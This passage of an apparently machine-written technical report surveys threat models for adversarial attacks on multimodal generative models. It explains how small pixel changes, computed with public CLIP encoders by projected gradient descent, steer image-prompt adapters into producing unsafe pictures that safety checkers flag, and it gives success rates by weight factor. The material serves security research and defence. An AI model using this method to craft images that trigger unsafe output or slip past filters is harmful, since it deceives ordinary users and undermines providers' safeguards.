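# Threat models for white-box and surrogate attacks on deployed multimodal generative models

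## How a picture steers a generative model, and how small changes mislead it

Multimodal generative models work with more than one kind of data, most often text and pictures. Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a prompt, and many also accept a picture as part of the prompt. Vision-language models take pictures and text together and produce text. Both usually pass an input picture through an image encoder first, a network that turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers describing its content. Training a good image encoder is expensive, so developers often build on one that someone else has published.

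A company can keep its generator secret while using an encoder that anyone can download. With the encoder, an attacker can compute how each pixel of a picture affects the embedding, then alter the picture so that it misleads the model. Researchers call this a white-box attack. An attacker who cannot get the encoder can alter the picture using a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also misleads the real one. People use the same technique to try to stop generators from imitating their photographs or paintings. How well these methods work depends on which parts of the model an outsider has, so researchers start with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

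### Image encoders and distances between embeddings

CLIP is the best-known image encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it together with a text encoder on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. At each step, they computed embeddings for a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to make each picture's embedding more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other 32,767 texts. Pictures with similar content end up with similar embeddings, even though nobody sorted them into categories beforehand. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, released its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes.

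Similarity between embeddings needs a measure, and two are common. Cosine similarity looks only at direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖u − v‖ = √(Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²)

Many papers use mean squared error instead, which is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank vectors differently. For example, (6, 8) points in the same direction as u = (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are 5 units apart. The vector (4, 3) has a lower cosine similarity to u, 0.96, but is only about 1.4 units away. When all vectors have length one, the two measures give the same ranking, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). Radford and colleagues scaled CLIP's embeddings to length one before comparing them,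 so training depended only on their direction.

Recognising a person takes finer distinctions than recognising a scene. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained face encoders whose embeddings hold 512 numbers and are scaled to lie on a sphere, so two faces are compared only by the angle between their embeddings. During training, each known person has a reference direction, and the encoder should place that person's photographs close to it. The method makes this harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a face and its correct direction. A face 40 degrees off is treated as if it were 69 degrees off, and its cosine falls from 0.77 to 0.36. To offset this penalty, the encoder must place one person's photographs very close together. Deng and colleagues then dropped the reference directions and kept the encoder, which can compare people who were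 not in the training data. They too published trained models.

### How a prompt guides a diffusion model

Most of the image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, the developer mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε,

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

where a larger t means more noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the value of t and a prompt, and has to predict the noise; the training penalises the squared error of that prediction. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, and at each step the sampler uses the network's prediction to take some of the noise out, until a picture remains.

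Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation needed for denoising by moving it out of pixel space. Their autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand the latent back into a picture. At a compression factor of 8 per side, for instance, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid, and the denoising happens on that grid. The part of the autoencoder that compresses the picture is also called an encoder, but it preserves appearance well enough for reconstruction, whereas an image encoder such as CLIP produces output that describes what the picture shows.

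The prompt enters through layers called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a row of vectors, roughly one per word. Each location in the latent produces a query, and each prompt vector produces a key and a value. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a key, the layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ scores every location against every word. The softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a mix of the words' values in those proportions. If a location scores 2 against "dog" and 0 against "beach", it takes about 88 per cent of its information from "dog" and 12 per cent from "beach". The survey *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains that these shares determine which aspects of the prompt influence which regions of the picture.

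Samplers usually strengthen the prompt's influence further with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. At a common guidance scale of 7.5, it takes 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction without it. This also amplifies the effect of any errors in the prompt vectors.

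### One image prompt through IP-Adapter

Cross-attention doesn't require the prompt to be text, so an image-prompt adapter can let an already trained text-to-image model take a picture as a prompt. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, built at Tencent AI Lab for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open latent diffusion model.

Suppose a user supplies a photograph of a red armchair and the text "in a forest". A CLIP image encoder converts the whole photograph into one embedding. Ye and colleagues used an encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, and kept its weights fixed during training. A small projection network, with one linear layer and a normalisation step, then converts the embedding into four vectors of the same length as the text vectors, so the rest of the model receives the photograph much like a four-word prompt.

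Earlier adapters simply appended such image vectors to the text vectors and sent both through the existing cross-attention layers. Ye and colleagues argued that these layers had learned to read text and would lose whatever is specific to the picture. They therefore placed a new image layer beside each of the model's 16 text cross-attention layers. The new layer uses the same queries, since the locations in the latent are the same, but has its own keys K′ and values V′, computed from the image vectors. The model adds the two results:

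output = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

Here λ is the weight factor, which sets how strongly the image prompt counts relative to the text prompt. At λ = 0 the armchair has no influence and the original text-to-image model returns. Raising λ makes the image term larger and leaves the text term unchanged. The text term is therefore still in the formula at λ = 1.0, although the documentation of Hugging Face's *IP-Adapter* describes that value as conditioning on the image alone. To use only the image, Ye and colleagues set λ to 1.0 and also left the text prompt empty.

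Training updated only the projection network and the new keys and values, about 22 million parameters, on some 10 million picture–text pairs. In the evaluation, each model generated four pictures for each of 5,000 image prompts, and its score was the CLIP similarity between output and prompt. IP-Adapter scored 0.828, compared with 0.736 for the best of the other adapters, 0.810 for a version of Stable Diffusion with 870 million retrained parameters, and 0.858 for a model trained from scratch for image prompts. Because training leaves the base model unchanged, the same adapter also works with many custom models that hobbyists and companies have derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

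The frozen encoder matters most for security because the image prompt reaches the denoising network only through it. Two pictures with the same encoder output are therefore the same prompt, however different they look to a person. The encoder is also a known file. The *IP-Adapter Model Card* lists the two that the released adapters use, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 with 632 million parameters and the larger ViT-bigG-14 with 1.8 billion. Newer generators still have this dependence. When hlky (2024), in *Support Flux IP Adapter*, added an adapter for the Flux generator to Hugging Face's software library, the example code loaded OpenAI's public CLIP ViT-L/14.

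### What the adapter reads from the encoder

Adapters differ in how much of the encoder's output they use. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) sorts them into global, grid and mixed types.

The armchair example used a global adapter, which takes a single embedding of the whole picture. That embedding captures content and style well but loses detail, as Ye and colleagues acknowledged. A grid adapter takes its input from one layer earlier in the encoder, where each small patch of the picture still has its own vector. A ViT-H-14 encoder divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and adds one summary vector. According to the model card *CLIP ViT H 14 448*, this gives 257 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or nearly 329,000 in all. In Ye and colleagues' grid adapter, a small transformer condenses these into 16 vectors for the cross-attention layers. The generated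 pictures stay closer to the reference picture but also copy its layout, which can make them less varied. Released grid adapters usually have "Plus" in their names.

Neither design reliably keeps a person's identity, and Ye and colleagues listed consistency with a specific subject as an open weakness. Mixed adapters address this for faces by adding an embedding from a face-recognition network. According to Tencent AI Lab's *IP-Adapter-FaceID Model Card* (2023), the first FaceID adapter replaced the CLIP embedding with a face embedding. The later Plus versions use both, with the face embedding controlling identity and CLIP features controlling the structure of the face. The result then depends on two encoders, and a picture altered to mislead CLIP may not mislead the face network. Both encoders are public, however. The FaceID code takes its face embeddings from InsightFace, an open face-analysis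 library whose models are free to download for non-commercial research.

### How a vision-language model reads a picture

Vision-language models connect an encoder to a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, which predicts text piece by piece. There are several ways to make the connection. Flamingo, an early system, inserted cross-attention layers into a frozen language model, much as IP-Adapter later did for image generation. LLaVA took a simpler route, which *MemVLN* (2026) summarises: a linear layer maps the features from a frozen CLIP encoder into the space where the language model represents words. If z stands for the encoder's features and P for the projection, the language model receives the sequence

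[P(z); text]

and processes the visual vectors as if they were words at the start of the prompt. Many later models keep this arrangement with a slightly larger projection network. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, combines a vision encoder, a projector and the language model Qwen3.

A vision-language model and an image generator with an adapter share the same exposed first stage, but they can differ in whether the finished product still uses the public encoder. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common two-stage recipe in which developers train the projector alone and then together with the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of Qwen 2.5 VL first trained the encoder with a CLIP-style objective and then continued training it together with the projector and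 the language model. After such training, an encoder no longer computes quite the same function as before, so an attacker who has only the earlier version has an approximation of the deployed one.

### Adversarial images and projected gradient descent

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a model produce the wrong output. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defined the problem for classifiers, where the wrong output is a wrong label. An encoder outputs an embedding, not a label, so the attacker picks a target embedding. For example, an altered picture of an armchair should still look like an armchair to a person, while its embedding moves close to that of a bicycle.

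"Slightly" is usually defined by a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Digital pictures store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software commonly rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows a change of eight levels up or down, about 3 per cent of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Most viewers will miss such a change in a textured photograph, though it can show up in a clear sky. The budget is a convenient stand-in for what people notice, and Mądry and colleagues themselves called broader notions of visual similarity an important direction for research.

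Eight levels are enough because a picture has so many values. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, and the attacker may move each one in whichever direction raises the cosine similarity to the target. Suppose the similarity changes with each value at a slope of 0.0001, with values on a 0-to-1 scale. Moving every value by 8/255 in the helpful direction then changes the similarity by about 0.47. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.001. This is why ordinary camera noise is harmless and why an attacker needs to know the helpful directions. These come from the gradient, which gives the slope for every pixel value at once. Anyone with the encoder's weights can compute it exactly.

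The sum above assumes that the slopes stay constant, and in a real network they shift as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. In the version for encoders,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇D(xₜ)))

where t now counts steps of the attack, D is the distance between the current picture's embedding and the target embedding, ∇D is its gradient, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Mądry and colleagues wrote a plus sign in place of the minus because they wanted to increase a classifier's error, whereas here the attacker wants to decrease a distance. One step for a single pixel, late in an attack with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, could look like this:

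| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Allowed range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 |
| Value before the step | 127 | 60 | 208 |
| Gradient of the distance | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Value after moving one level | 128 | 59 | 209 |
| Value after projection | 128 | 59 | 208 |

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so red and green both move by one level although their slopes differ fifteenfold. Blue is already at the limit of its budget, so the projection returns it to 208. Chen and colleagues used this budget and step size, with 500 steps per picture. Because the steps are whole levels, the finished picture can be saved in a lossless format without rounding.

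Researchers treat projected gradient descent as the standard test of robustness because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who restarted the method from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. The evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and 32 × 32 photographs, and using the method as the standard test for large encoders is best seen as a well-supported habit.

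The choice of D also affects the result. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it loses nothing on a face embedding that the adapter scales to length one. It is less clear which measure suits grid features, because CLIP's training never compared them directly. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the weight factor to generate pictures more or less similar to their prompts, then checking how well each measure on grid features tracked that similarity. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.857 or better for every encoder they tried. Mean squared error did worse, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.82 (negative because a larger error means less similarity). They used a CLIP score to judge how similar the pictures were, which may have favoured the cosine measure somewhat.

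## What an attacker can know about each part of a deployed system

Projected gradient descent requires the weights of the network under attack, so every result obtained with it assumes that the attacker has them. A threat model states that assumption, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count the threat model as part of the defence. If a developer calls a system robust without saying against whom, the claim is either impossible to test or trivial to refute, for example by replacing the whole picture.

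The usual threat-model fields (goal, knowledge and abilities) suit a laboratory test in which the attacker gives the image directly to the model. Image prompts often reach a generator less directly, so it helps to list the budget separately and to add fields for who submits the image and what happens to the file before it reaches the model. The table shows these fields for an attack on an image service and for the reverse case, in which owners add protective noise to their own images to stop generators from imitating them.

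| Field | Attack on an image service | Protective noise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A particular output that the user did not ask for | A failed imitation of any kind |
| Knowledge | Weights of the public image encoder | Weights of public models, and a guess about which one the imitator uses |
| Abilities | Publishing pictures on the web | Altering the picture before anyone else has it |
| Budget | Small enough that users notice nothing, often 8/255 | As much as the owner will accept in a published picture |
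| Who submits the picture | An unsuspecting user | The imitator |
| What happens to the file | Websites and users may compress, resize or crop it | The imitator may also process it on purpose to remove the noise |

The budget also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 4/255, an attack at 16/255 is informative but does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly. They defend such limits as a minimum test, because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

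### White-box, partial and black-box access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, so the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Another grey-box attacker knows the feature representation, the numbers a system extracts from an input before its main model starts work. This case is the closest to an attack on an image generator with a public encoder.

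These definitions describe knowledge of a whole system, but for a generator assembled from downloaded and private parts, it is more useful to define access part by part. White-box access to a component then means having its weights, and partial access means having white-box access to some components but not others. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. The definition of white-box access omits training data because computing a gradient doesn't require it. Someone who has downloaded CLIP without its training pairs can run projected gradient descent on it with exact gradients, even though the official wording classes them as a grey-box attacker.

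An attacker can get partial access to a generator built on CLIP by downloading the public encoder, without an account with the service. Public encoders therefore weaken Vassilev and colleagues' argument that black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from a US non-profit research organisation, treats public files in a similar way. If the files include parts of the production model, an attacker can use those parts directly to make adversarial images. Otherwise the attacker needs a proxy model, which most researchers call a surrogate. According to MITRE, the attacker can use a published model, train one from public data and code that resemble the target's, or train one on the target's answers. In this report, a stand-in is a surrogate obtained without querying the target, and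 a trained copy is one trained on the target's answers. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an adversarial image should carry over to the target if the surrogate is close enough to it. Experiments are needed to determine how close it must be.

### The parts of a generator and their gradients

Write f for the image encoder, P for the projection network and G for everything after it, so that a picture x leads to the output y = G(P(f(x))). By the chain rule, the effect of the pixels on the output is a product with one factor for each stage:

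∂y/∂x = G′(P(f(x))) · P′(f(x)) · f′(x)

An attacker with the whole system can compute every factor of the gradient and steer the output directly. An attacker with just the encoder f can compute only f′(x), but this is often enough. Pictures with the same embedding are the same prompt to the private stages, so the attacker can alter the picture x to move f(x) towards the embedding of a picture that would produce the desired output, without knowing how those stages work.

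Chen and colleagues tested an attack on IDM-VTON, a system that shows a shopper wearing a garment from a photograph. The system's adapter uses a public encoder, but the attacker had no access to the separate network that handles the garment's texture. Images made using only the encoder still misled the system in most trials.

| Part | Usually public? | What its gradients would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
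| Image encoder | Yes in systems with released adapters; often in newer generators | Pixel changes that move the embedding to a chosen target |
| Projection network | Yes in released adapters, though a provider can train a private one | The directions in the embedding that affect the generator most |
| Adapter layers | As for the projection network | The effect of the image prompt at each location, alongside the text |
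| Diffusion backbone | Yes for open models, no for closed services | Direct control of the generated picture, at a high computing cost |
| Image autoencoder | Yes for open models, and for some hosted ones | Pixel changes that distort the latent, and with it any edit or imitation that starts from the latent |
| Safety filter | Mixed: developers have published several, but a provider need not disclose which one it runs | The effect of each pixel on the filter's verdict |
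| Secret key | No, by design | Nothing by itself, but without the key the attacker computes gradients for the wrong function |

An attacker who has the encoder can use the projection network's gradients to make the attack more efficient. Suppose the projection network multiplies one entry of the embedding by 3 and another by 0.1. An attacker who knows this can concentrate the allowed pixel changes on altering the first entry, whereas an attacker with only the encoder treats both entries alike and uses some of those changes on the one that matters little. A provider who trains a private projection network therefore makes the attack somewhat less efficient, but the encoder in front of it is still the public one.

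The backbone gives an attacker the most control but takes the most compute to attack. With 50 denoising steps and classifier-free guidance, generating one picture takes 100 passes through the network, and the gradient has to travel back through all of them. A 500-step attack would need 50,000 passes through the backbone, compared with 500 through the encoder, so even an attacker who has downloaded the entire system has a reason to start with the encoder.

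### Which encoders current generators use

Systems with add-on adapters use very few encoders. Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of generator, adapter and task. All twelve used one of three public CLIP encoders, and eight used ViT-H-14. Three combinations for faces also used a face encoder from InsightFace. An attacker who knew only that a system had an adapter could have guessed ViT-H-14 and been right two times in three.

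Many generators released since 2025 accept pictures without an add-on adapter, and they often use a vision-language model where earlier systems used CLIP. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, accepts up to ten reference pictures at once. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) lists its main parts as a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, a transformer that generates the picture, and an autoencoder. Sources describe the vision-language model's role differently. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it interprets both text and pictures, while Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists it as the text encoder and says the autoencoder converts pictures to latents. If reference pictures reach the generator only through the autoencoder, an attacker gains nothing by using one to mislead the vision-language model.

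Black Forest Labs sells access to two FLUX.2 variants, [pro] and [flex], and has released the weights of a third, [dev]. It says that all FLUX.2 backbones use the same autoencoder, which it has published under a licence that permits commercial use. An attacker targeting the hosted variants therefore starts with access to their autoencoder, although their backbones are private.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image processes an input picture through two routes. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the vision-language model Qwen-VL extracts the picture's meaning, the autoencoder preserves its visual detail, and the generator receives both. If an attacker alters a picture in a way that misleads only Qwen-VL, the autoencoder still passes on the original's detail, so the generator receives conflicting information. Most CLIP adapters have only one route, so attacks on them offer little guidance on which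 of the two would have more influence on the output.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that uses Qwen3-VL, another model whose weights Alibaba has released, as its encoder. The Decoder reported that Alibaba kept those weights frozen while training the generator. If so, the public weights are identical to those in the deployed encoder. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reported that the company also released version 2.1, which combines generation and editing, in September 2026.

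A generator can have a multimodal component without accepting images as input. According to Hugging Face's *HunyuanImage 2.1* (2025), Tencent's generator of that name uses a multimodal language model to encode text prompts. In plain text-to-image use, an attacker can't submit an adversarial image to it.

Other recent releases use different designs. TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026) covers a model from November 2026 that edits existing pictures as well as generating new ones. In the same month NVIDIA released Nemotron-Labs-Image, which predicts a picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, instead of using diffusion. A decoder then turns the pieces into pixels. *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports that NVIDIA published the weights together with the 642-million-parameter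 network that converts between pictures and pieces, but only for non-commercial research and evaluation. That licence does not stop an attacker from getting the file, so a threat model should count the weights as public.

Closed services can disclose far less. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 and offers it through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and an API. The Chinese outlet 财经网 reported that the model is 50 per cent faster than its predecessor and gives users finer control over details when they edit a picture in several rounds (*OpenAI发布图像生成模型Images2.6*, 2026). An outsider cannot tell from such facts which network encodes an uploaded picture, so an attacker has to assume black-box access and guess which surrogate to use.

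### An attack with three parties

Most attacks on image services involve two parties, an attacker who sends inputs and a provider who returns outputs. Only the attacker sees the outputs, and the inputs can look as strange as the attacker likes. Chen and colleagues proposed a threat model with a third party, an ordinary user who finds a picture online and uploads it as a prompt, perhaps to imitate the style of a famous painting.

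In this threat model, the attacker has all the public image encoders in the system but no other part of it, and can publish harmless-looking pictures on the web. The user expects output that matches the picture and does not want anything inappropriate. The attacker wants such users to see inappropriate output and conclude that the service is biased towards it. The provider wants to give faithful results and avoid inappropriate ones, but cannot tell this user from any other and gives everyone the same service.

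In this arrangement, the attacker has a stricter budget for changes to the picture, because the person who chooses it must not notice them. However, the attacker never contacts the service, so query limits, account closures and records of suspicious behaviour would affect the user instead.

Refusing to answer is reasonable when the person asking is the attacker, who then gets nothing. In the three-party case, the refusal goes to someone who uploaded what looks like an ordinary painting and wanted a picture in the same style. Chen and colleagues add that the user learns from a message about blocked content that the service produced something inappropriate, even if the picture stays hidden. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, the attacker set out to violate integrity, which means making a system produce wrong output. The refusal prevents that, but the attacker still causes a small loss of availability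 because a legitimate user can't get the service.

A refusal is still useful because it keeps the inappropriate picture off the user's screen. To also serve the user, the provider would have to recover the unaltered picture's embedding, which a filter placed after the encoder cannot access.

The assumption that users will blame the provider has less support. Chen and colleagues cite Google's decision in February 2024 to stop its AI tool from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically inaccurate ones, but they did not survey users. The example shows that complaints about output can force a company to act, but the fault there was in the product, and anyone could reproduce it with a plain text prompt. A provider facing the three-party attack could show that one copy of a painting causes the problem while another does not.

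### Whether the altered picture reaches the generator

The attack works only if users find the altered copy and choose it over the others. Chen and colleagues reason that popular pictures exist online in many copies and that users choose among them more or less at random. Suppose a painting has 200 ordinary copies and the attacker adds 10 altered ones. A user choosing at random would then pick an altered copy about 5 per cent of the time. If one user in ten uses a service with the targeted encoder, 10,000 people looking for an image prompt would produce about 48 uploads that could succeed.

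Search engines put a few copies at the top and most people look no further, so real choices are not random. The expected number could be close to zero for an attacker whose copies rank low, or much higher for one who can attract traffic. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone can buy advertising, but they did not measure how many users an attacker could reach this way. This gap is less serious than it looks because the attacker wants to damage a company's reputation, and a few dozen widely shared complaints may be enough. An attacker who needed a specific person to upload a specific file would have a much harder task.

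The alteration must also survive any processing the picture undergoes before it reaches the generator. Chen and colleagues saved their pictures in a lossless format and assumed that the generator receives exactly those pixel values. But many websites convert uploads to JPEG, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a set of frequencies, and rounds each frequency value to a multiple of some step. Changing each pixel by eight levels, up or down at random, changes a typical frequency value by about 8. If the alteration raises a value from 41 to 49, a step of 20 rounds both to 40 and erases the change, while a step of 5 rounds them to 40 and 50, so they remain different.

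Chen and colleagues left compression out of their main tests because including it could have made the system look safer than it is. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so an attack that ignores it may fail even though an attacker who plans for it may succeed. Their pictures misled the online demonstrations of two systems, IDM-VTON and Kolors, which shows that the alterations can survive some real services' processing. They noted that stronger compression might stop the alterations and cited earlier work on alterations designed to withstand it. Neither demonstration shows what happens to a copy that has passed through a hosting site's compression and then a user's screenshot or crop. The three-party attack is therefore well supported from the moment of upload, but the steps before that are largely conjectural.

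### Kerckhoffs's principle and model weights

Cryptographers have long been wary of relying on a secret design, and the same concern applies to keeping an encoder secret to avoid the exposure that comes with a public one. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They therefore recommend white-box tests, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

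Under their rules, a defender may keep a small secret if the defender can efficiently replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify. A fixed random vector added to a network's output does not, because an attacker who can compute the output without the vector can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

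The weights of an image encoder are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. To replace them, the provider has to train or obtain another encoder, then retrain the projection network and adapter layers that depend on it, because the new encoder arranges its embeddings differently. Each answer to a query can also reveal something about the weights, and attackers can use many answers to train a copy. The adapter is much smaller and easier to replace, but an attacker who has the encoder doesn't need it.

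A provider can keep its weights private without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which limits what a claim of security may rest on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) allows secret weights in a threat model, provided that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system. It does not count a defence as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right for a worst-case guarantee, but delay can still matter to a provider deciding what to publish. Hiding an encoder may turn a free download into weeks of work and deter attackers who have little to gain.

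Some defences for neural networks rely on a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed adding a key-dependent transformation to a classifier whose design is otherwise public. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how the system transforms each image before the network receives it, and the defender can change the key by retraining the network. The threat model assumes that attackers never see outputs computed with the correct key, but a public image service reveals such an output whenever it answers a query.

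The more modest method in *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds a different key into each copy of a network. Someone who can query one copy can still construct adversarial images for it, but those images should not work on copies with other keys. This would be useful against the three-party attack, in which a single altered picture threatens every service that shares an encoder. However, all three proposals concern classifiers, and a keyed image generator would need an encoder trained for its own key. The provider would then lose most of the saving from using a public encoder.

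## Attacks on the public image encoder behind an adapter

Chen and colleagues tested how much an attacker can control the finished picture using only the public encoder. All five text-to-image systems they tried produced mostly unsafe pictures when given altered paintings as image prompts with a high weight factor, although the paintings still looked ordinary.

### Matching the embedding of a target picture

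The attacker starts with two pictures: a harmless one, x, that a user might choose as an image prompt, and a target, x*, with the unsafe content that the attacker wants in the output. The attack looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

minimise D(f(x′), f(x*)) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where f is the public encoder, D is a distance between embeddings and ε is the perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent solves this just as it would turn an armchair's embedding into a bicycle's.

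The attacker cares about the output, y = G(P(f(x′))), but the attack objective omits the projection network P and the later stages G. This works because the adapter was trained to generate images that resemble the image prompt, so submitting the target image directly would usually produce unsafe output. An altered image with exactly the same embedding would then produce it too.

Real attacks only get close. Suppose that moving the embedding by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. Then

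‖G(P(f(x′))) − G(P(f(x*)))‖ ≤ L · ‖f(x′) − f(x*)‖

L is unknown for these generators and could be large, so the inequality explains the idea but does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. There is some evidence that the output follows the embedding closely. *TrustCLIP* (2026), a study of how to keep visual features private, treats IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion as a near-optimal decoder of CLIP features because it was trained on millions of pairs of pictures and features. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an independent classifier recognised the target in none of the altered pictures, but in 64 per cent of the pictures that a generator made from their embeddings. This suggests that the altered picture does not resemble the target to people or to other networks, and that the resemblance appears only when a generator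 decodes the embedding.

D depends on the pixels only through f, so the attacker can make x′ without running the diffusion model or knowing the text prompt, starting noise or weight factor that the user will choose.

### Twelve systems and two detectors

Of Chen and colleagues' twelve combinations of generator, adapter and task, five were for text-to-image generation, six for inpainting and one for virtual try-on. Inpainting fills in a selected part of a picture, here the face in a portrait. The generators were Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and Kolors, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. The standard perturbation budget was 8/255.

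Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each condition. For text-to-image, they altered 20 paintings and combined each with 50 text prompts. For the other tasks, they combined 20 faces with 50 portraits, and 20 garments with 50 photographs of people. They compared the results with 1,000 pictures made from the unaltered originals and 250 made from the target itself.

Two automatic detectors checked the text-to-image and try-on outputs. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses CLIP to evaluate the whole picture. For faces, the measures were the similarity between the generated and target faces, according to a face-recognition network, and the CLIP similarity between the two pictures.

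The thousand pictures provide less information than a thousand independent trials would, because the 50 made from each painting share the same alteration. If the outcome depended only on the painting, there would be 20 independent trials, and a rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points instead of 2.5. The real margin is between these two figures. It is small compared with the differences between altered and unaltered paintings, but a gap of a few points between two generators is weak evidence that they differ.

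### Results by weight factor

The table shows the percentage of text-to-image outputs that the safety checker flagged. Each cell gives the figure for altered paintings first, then the figure for the target itself. All results are for the cosine-similarity version of the attack.

| Generator and adapter type | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.50 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, global | 21.7 / 22.0 | 86.5 / 94.8 | 94.8 / 99.6 | 95.3 / 100 |
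| Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid | 6.6 / 5.6 | 69.8 / 69.6 | 94.8 / 100 | 94.6 / 100 |
| SDXL, global | 1.6 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 63.6 | 79.9 / 92.8 | 85.1 / 95.6 |
| SDXL, grid | 1.1 / 2.4 | 49.6 / 58.0 | 94.7 / 99.6 | 95.8 / 100 |
| Kolors, grid | 1.1 / 4.0 | 46.6 / 86.8 | 76.0 / 100 | 77.0 / 100 |

With unaltered paintings, the checker flagged 0.1 to 7.0 per cent. For the attack, NudeNet gave lower figures than the checker, at 22.4 to 76.0 per cent with a weight of 0.50 and 54.1 to 81.4 per cent with a weight of 1.00. For unaltered paintings, NudeNet's figure was at most 2.0 per cent at any weight.

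At a weight of 0.25, the adapter hardly followed the image prompt, so even the target rarely produced unsafe output. The low rates at that weight are therefore not evidence that the systems resisted the attack. As the weight increases, the generator follows both the target and the altered painting more closely. A user who raises the weight to imitate a painting's style more faithfully unknowingly strengthens the attack.

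### What the detectors get wrong

In Chen and colleagues' checks on text-to-image outputs, NudeNet missed between 4.4 and 14.4 per cent of unsafe pictures, depending on the system, and the safety checker missed between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent. False alarms were rare, at no more than 1.2 per cent, except that the checker reached 5.6 per cent on SDXL with a grid adapter. If these rates also hold for the attacked outputs, a standard correction gives

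true share = (flagged share − false alarms) / (1 − misses − false alarms)

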